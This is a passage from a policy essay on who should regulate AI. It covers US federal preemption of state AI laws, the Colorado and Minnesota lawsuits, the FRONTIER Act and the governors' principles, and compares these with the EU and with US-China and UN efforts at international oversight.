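In *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan identifies two open questions: who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and whether each government may set its own threshold for reporting. OpenAI's filings raised the same questions in the EU, but no court or authority can answer them for the two governments. If each government sets the threshold alone, it can avoid reporting its most embarrassing incidents.

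Wang also recounts a near miss that CNN reported a week before the agreement. In spring 2026, an AI-generated analysis led American forces to believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. They had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and stopped them. Wang infers from the dates that the incident prompted the channel, but neither government has confirmed this. The analyst contained the error locally, faster than a call to Beijing could have. The channel would have mattered if nobody had caught the mistake before the boarding, because China would have needed a quick and credible explanation.

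The quality of that explanation would depend on trust the two sides had already built. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would be a good start, since they would test the line and show each side what the other considers worth reporting. Even a well-used channel could only pass on a warning, and each government would still have to make its own developers and armed forces act on it.

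## Federal, state and international authority over AI outside the EU

The United States is having much the same dispute as the EU over who should regulate AI, but it has no subsidiarity rule. Its constitution lists the powers of Congress and leaves the rest to the states, which resembles the EU's principle of conferral. Congress can regulate commerce between the states, and courts read that power broadly enough to include almost any AI product sold across the country. Once Congress has the power to act, it doesn't have to show that the states would do the job badly.

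### How preemption works

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It is express if a federal statute names the kinds of state law it overrides. It is implied if a company can't obey both laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law.

Congress also chooses how much state law to displace. Suppose it required developers to report any death linked to a chatbot within 15 days. Tennessee could still require a report within three days if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

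A federal agency can preempt state law only with power that Congress has given it, and a president can't preempt it by order alone. This limit has shaped the dispute over state AI rules, because Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a law preempting them.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill put no federal rules in their place. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. When the idea returned that autumn, NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, asked for a federal baseline that would leave state protections intact.

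President Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some states force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders.

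The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when its statute overrides state law. White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state rules. The draft could not preempt state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres or rules on the states' own use of AI, but these exemptions do not limit which laws the task force can challenge.

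The White House's recommendations to Congress, published on 20 March 2026, sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

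The FTC's theory depends on treating a state's anti-discrimination rule as an order to deceive. Suppose a hiring tool ranks men higher because they stayed longer in past jobs, and a state requires the developer to correct this. The FTC might argue that the corrected ranking misleads the employer. But a ranking is not a plain statement of fact, and the developer could avoid deceiving the employer by disclosing the correction. The proposal is also only a policy statement, which normally carries much less weight in court than a statute or binding regulation.

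### Colorado and Minnesota in court

Colorado's 2024 law to prevent discrimination by AI in employment and other areas was the only state law that the executive order singled out. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. xAI sued in April, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law (PPC Land (2026)). The department argued that the law violated the constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it would make developers discriminate by race and sex (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026)).

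No judge ruled on that argument. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while a request to block it was pending (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement law that relies mainly on giving people notice and that, in EPIC's view, removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025, before anyone sued. The FTC's July proposal still targeted the law Colorado had repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

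From 1 August 2026, Minnesota banned AI tools that add realistic intimate parts to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted free speech, and the Justice Department supported the company (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to sue. The judge also found that the public interest clearly favoured the state, but did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. xAI has appealed.

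An American court approaches the question differently, as these cases show. The parties argued about rights to free speech and equal treatment, which limit any government, so nobody had to decide whether Minnesota or Washington would protect people better.

### Congress moves towards a floor

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it included federal rules for the most advanced models. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project still objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

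The sponsors rewrote the draft in seven weeks and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. A press release on Capitol Releases credits the campaign group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the first version, with helping to narrow the preemption. The new text would stop states from adding substantive duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, their rules for deployers and users, and their protections for minors. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a supporter explains that the bill covers developers according to their spending on AI research, which avoids the problem that more efficient training has caused for state laws based on computation.

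On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. In the example based on Oates, a common minimum did better than either purely local rules or one uniform rule. But a floor does not give companies a single rule, and somebody has to decide which law is more protective. If the federal law required a full incident report within 15 days and New York required a brief one within three, New York's law would protect people sooner but with less information. A sensible floor would let New York require the early report in addition to the full one.

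Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a stricter federal law that would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their September draft included a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. None of these proposals has become law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which Smith (2026) expects in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* to make a federal standard possible without ending the patchwork of state laws. But the president could still veto a bill, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. If the new Congress wants strong rules and the president will sign only weak ones, states will keep their powers by default.

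### What the governors proposed

On 22 November the National Governors Association, which includes governors of both parties, proposed its own principles for dividing the work. *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) presents them as advice to the incoming Congress and as a way to make state laws more consistent. Governors Wes Moore of Maryland, Mike Braun of Indiana, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah led the effort.

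The governors want the federal government to deal with national and international risks from the development of AI. States would protect consumers, workers and children, and govern how people and organisations use AI within the states' own responsibilities. *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models, and want developers to report serious incidents and security breaches. They say safeguards should match credible evidence of risk, and governments should review them regularly. They asked Congress to be careful about overriding state laws and to avoid rules that favour large companies over small ones.

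Applying the five questions would lead to a similar result. A dangerous model can harm people in every state, while a state can usually see how its own employers and schools use AI. The governors' position is also useful evidence because they gave up the most prominent part of AI oversight, which officials who simply wanted power would have had no reason to do.

Dividing authority between Congress and the states is harder when one product raises both kinds of risk. Suppose Utah wants companion chatbots to stop flirting with 14-year-olds. If the developer can comply with an age setting that applies only in Utah, other states are unaffected. But if it has to retrain the model for the whole country, Utah's rule also changes the chatbot for teenagers in Ohio. Congress could therefore let states regulate settings and products, and reserve for itself rules that can only work by changing the underlying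 model.

### The case for one federal rule

National security is the best reason for federal control. Testing whether a model helps with nuclear weapons may require secret information that California's officials can't see. The federal government can also negotiate with China, and it can restrict exports, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. In its framework, the White House asked Congress to make sure security agencies have the technical capacity to evaluate advanced systems (National Governors Association's *In Summary*). A state would struggle to build that capacity, and fifty states building it separately would waste the time of scarce experts.

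The cost argument is plausible but has less evidence behind it. Legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. By June 2026 they had introduced more than in the year before, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, cited in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). Most bills never become law, so these counts overstate how many laws companies have to obey. The executive order contains no cost estimate. A large developer can handle several reporting forms, while a start-up with ten employees may have to pay a lawyer before it can sell a hiring tool in another state.

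The FRONTIER Act would do little for that start-up. It would remove differences between state rules for large developers, which can best afford to comply with varying rules, but not for deployers, many of which are small. Treating the two groups differently makes sense if the aim is to control dangerous capabilities, but the Act's supporters can't also cite the start-up's legal bills as a reason to pass it.

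State laws can also differ without conflicting. If New York requires an incident report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. Laws conflict when one state requires what another forbids, for example if one made developers keep every conversation for investigators and another made them delete conversations after 30 days. Congress could resolve such a conflict without taking over all AI regulation.

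The complaint about state borders is stronger. A developer may find it cheaper to follow California's rules everywhere than to make two versions of its model, so Californian voters partly govern people who can't vote in California. But this alone doesn't make a state law invalid. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers must house pigs whose meat is sold there, although most of the farmers were in other states.

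### The case for state laws

States have acted on AI while Congress has not. In late September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a weak measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress might plausibly pass before the elections. By then, California's law on frontier models had been in force for nine months, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois had passed its own bill.

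Congress has legislated on some uses of AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them. Minnesota's ban applies to the tools that make the images rather than to their publication, and it took effect four months before the EU's ban on such systems.

Supporters of state laws call the states "laboratories of democracy", and the frontier-model laws fit that description fairly well. California and New York required transparency and incident reports first, and the FRONTIER Act would make similar duties national. Colorado is a weaker example. It replaced a law that many people thought too burdensome, which is easier to do in one state than in Congress. But it did so before the law took effect, so nobody learned whether the original would have reduced discrimination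 or what it would have cost.

State experiments also need limits, because a state that found out by trial and error how much help with biological weapons is too much would endanger everyone else. The argument for state laws is therefore strong for hiring, companion chatbots and medical advice, but weak for setting the final limit on dangerous capabilities. Until the federal government sets that limit, however, state rules should be compared with having no binding rules at all.

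### What the lower level can do in each system

| Safeguard | EU member state | US state |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the higher level's powers | The treaties list them | The constitution lists them, but the power over commerce is very broad |
| Duty to show that the higher level would do better | Yes, though courts check it lightly | No |
| Vote on the law | The national government votes in the Council | The state government has no vote; the state's residents elect members of Congress |
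| Formal objection before the law passes | National parliaments have eight weeks | None; governors can lobby |
| Court challenge | Can argue conferral, proportionality or subsidiarity | Can argue that Congress or an agency lacked the power |
| Refusal to help enforce the law | No; the Commission can take the state to court | Yes, in general |

EU member states have more influence before a law passes than US states do. A governor has no vote in Congress comparable to the Portuguese government's vote in the Council, and Congress does not even have to reply to the governors' principles. The Supreme Court decided in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985) that states should look for protection mainly in the political process, but they have a smaller formal role in that process than EU governments have in theirs.

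Once a federal law has passed, a US state is in some ways better off than an EU member state. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order state officials to run a federal programme. If Congress wanted inspectors to check hospital chatbots, it would have to hire them or pay willing states to do it. Portugal, by contrast, had to set up authorities to enforce the AI Act whether or not it supported the Act. Congress can attach conditions to money it gives the states, but it has to state them clearly, so a president has a weaker legal basis for adding new conditions later. That may be why the executive order withholds broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

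The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, even though the US has no subsidiarity rule. Bargaining protected the states, much as it protected member states in the Council over the AI Office. But this protection depends on current politics, and a future Congress could pass the same moratorium by a simple majority in a budget bill if the Senate's rules allowed it.

### When the higher level blocks without replacing

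A ban on lower-level rules can be reasonable. In 1978 Congress deregulated airline fares and stopped states from setting their own, because it wanted to rely on competition instead. A supporter of the AI moratorium could similarly argue that state rules delay useful products for everyone and that companies will behave well enough without them. This argument is much weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't the developer's customers, because competition gives the developer little reason to protect them.

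In the example based on Oates, the three groups want a strictness of 2, 5 and 8, and the spillover is 8 per person, so the total loss under local rules is 8. If the higher level blocks those rules and sets none, and the absence of a rule counts as a strictness of 0, the average loss from disagreement is 31, and the unchanged spillover brings the total to 39. Even if developers voluntarily chose 5, the total would be 14, because the spillover would remain. Only someone who thinks most people are wrong to want any rule would favor blocking the local rules.

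Such a ban would be harder to justify under subsidiarity, since the EU would have to name an aim that it could achieve better than member states. In areas of shared power, member states can also legislate except to the extent that the EU has used its power. The objection in American law is narrower. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not simply forbid states to pass laws. Congress could probably avoid this problem by drafting the ban as a federal right for companies to operate without state AI rules, just as EU lawmakers can choose an aim that satisfies the subsidiarity test.

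The EU has this problem too. According to its preamble, the AI Act prevents member states from restricting AI systems unless the Act allows it, and the 2026 amendment postponed many of the Act's duties until December 2027. It is doubtful whether Portugal could pass its own general rules for credit-scoring systems in the meantime. The gap has an end date, unlike the one an open-ended American ban would create, but EU lawmakers have already moved that date once. A better rule for both systems would let lower levels of government act until the higher level's rules take effect, and again if those rules are postponed.

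### Promises above the state

No government or court has authority over the United States and China in the way that the EU has authority over Portugal. Countries have therefore relied on declarations. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

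For the companies that signed, this adds little to the EU's Code of Practice, which already covers both subjects in more detail. It may help countries outside the EU if the alerts reach them. But "where appropriate" lets the developer decide when it needs outside testing, and outsiders most need to check that decision.

On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A global framework would include countries that have no large AI developer but would still be harmed if a model were misused. A year is very little time to agree a treaty, but AI can change a lot in that time, so it would be better for the framework to settle who updates the tests than to fix particular numbers.

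The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have said less. After presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

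The two governments could have made these statements whether or not they had seriously agreed on anything. Both could say that a person had "taken part" in a strike even if an officer had only ten seconds to approve a list of targets. Without a shared text, neither could easily show that the other had broken its word.

### Which decisions belong at world level

Few AI decisions need a world authority. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, can supervise its own chatbot. Limits on the most dangerous capabilities meet the "scale or effects" condition because the harm can reach any country, most clearly when a model's weights are published. Warnings about faults in widely used models also have to cross borders, but a world body would only have to pass them on. Countries disagree too much about sex, religion and politics for a global content default. Images of child sexual abuse are an exception,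 because almost every country already bans them and the files spread across borders.

However, the treaty's test also requires the higher level to add value, and an international body that can't inspect laboratories or penalise governments may not do so. Individual countries can't do enough alone about dangerous capabilities, and no world body can yet do more than advise them. The test was written for a union that already had institutions, so it doesn't cover cases where both levels fall short.

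In practice, decisions about AI oversight stay with whoever can enforce them. The US government can act against OpenAI and Anthropic, the Chinese government against Moonshot, and the EU against any company that wants to sell in its market. Most other countries bear the risk but have little influence over these decisions.

Aviation suggests a partial solution. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets common safety standards and audits countries' compliance, while national authorities license the airlines and pilots. The agency can't ground an aircraft, but a country can refuse flights from another whose supervision falls below the standard. Governments could similarly agree on common capability tests, enforce them at home and close their markets to models from countries that don't. This would put real pressure on a company that sells its model as a service. It would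 do much less to control open weights, because governments have no equivalent of an airport where they can block copied files.

Such an agreement would need verification to last, because the United States and China have strong reasons to cheat and can't easily check each other. Each could start by sharing information that doesn't reveal military secrets, such as the results of a shared test on a model that a company is about to release. Unreleased models are harder to check and may be more dangerous, so an agreement that covered only public ones would leave out much of what each side fears.
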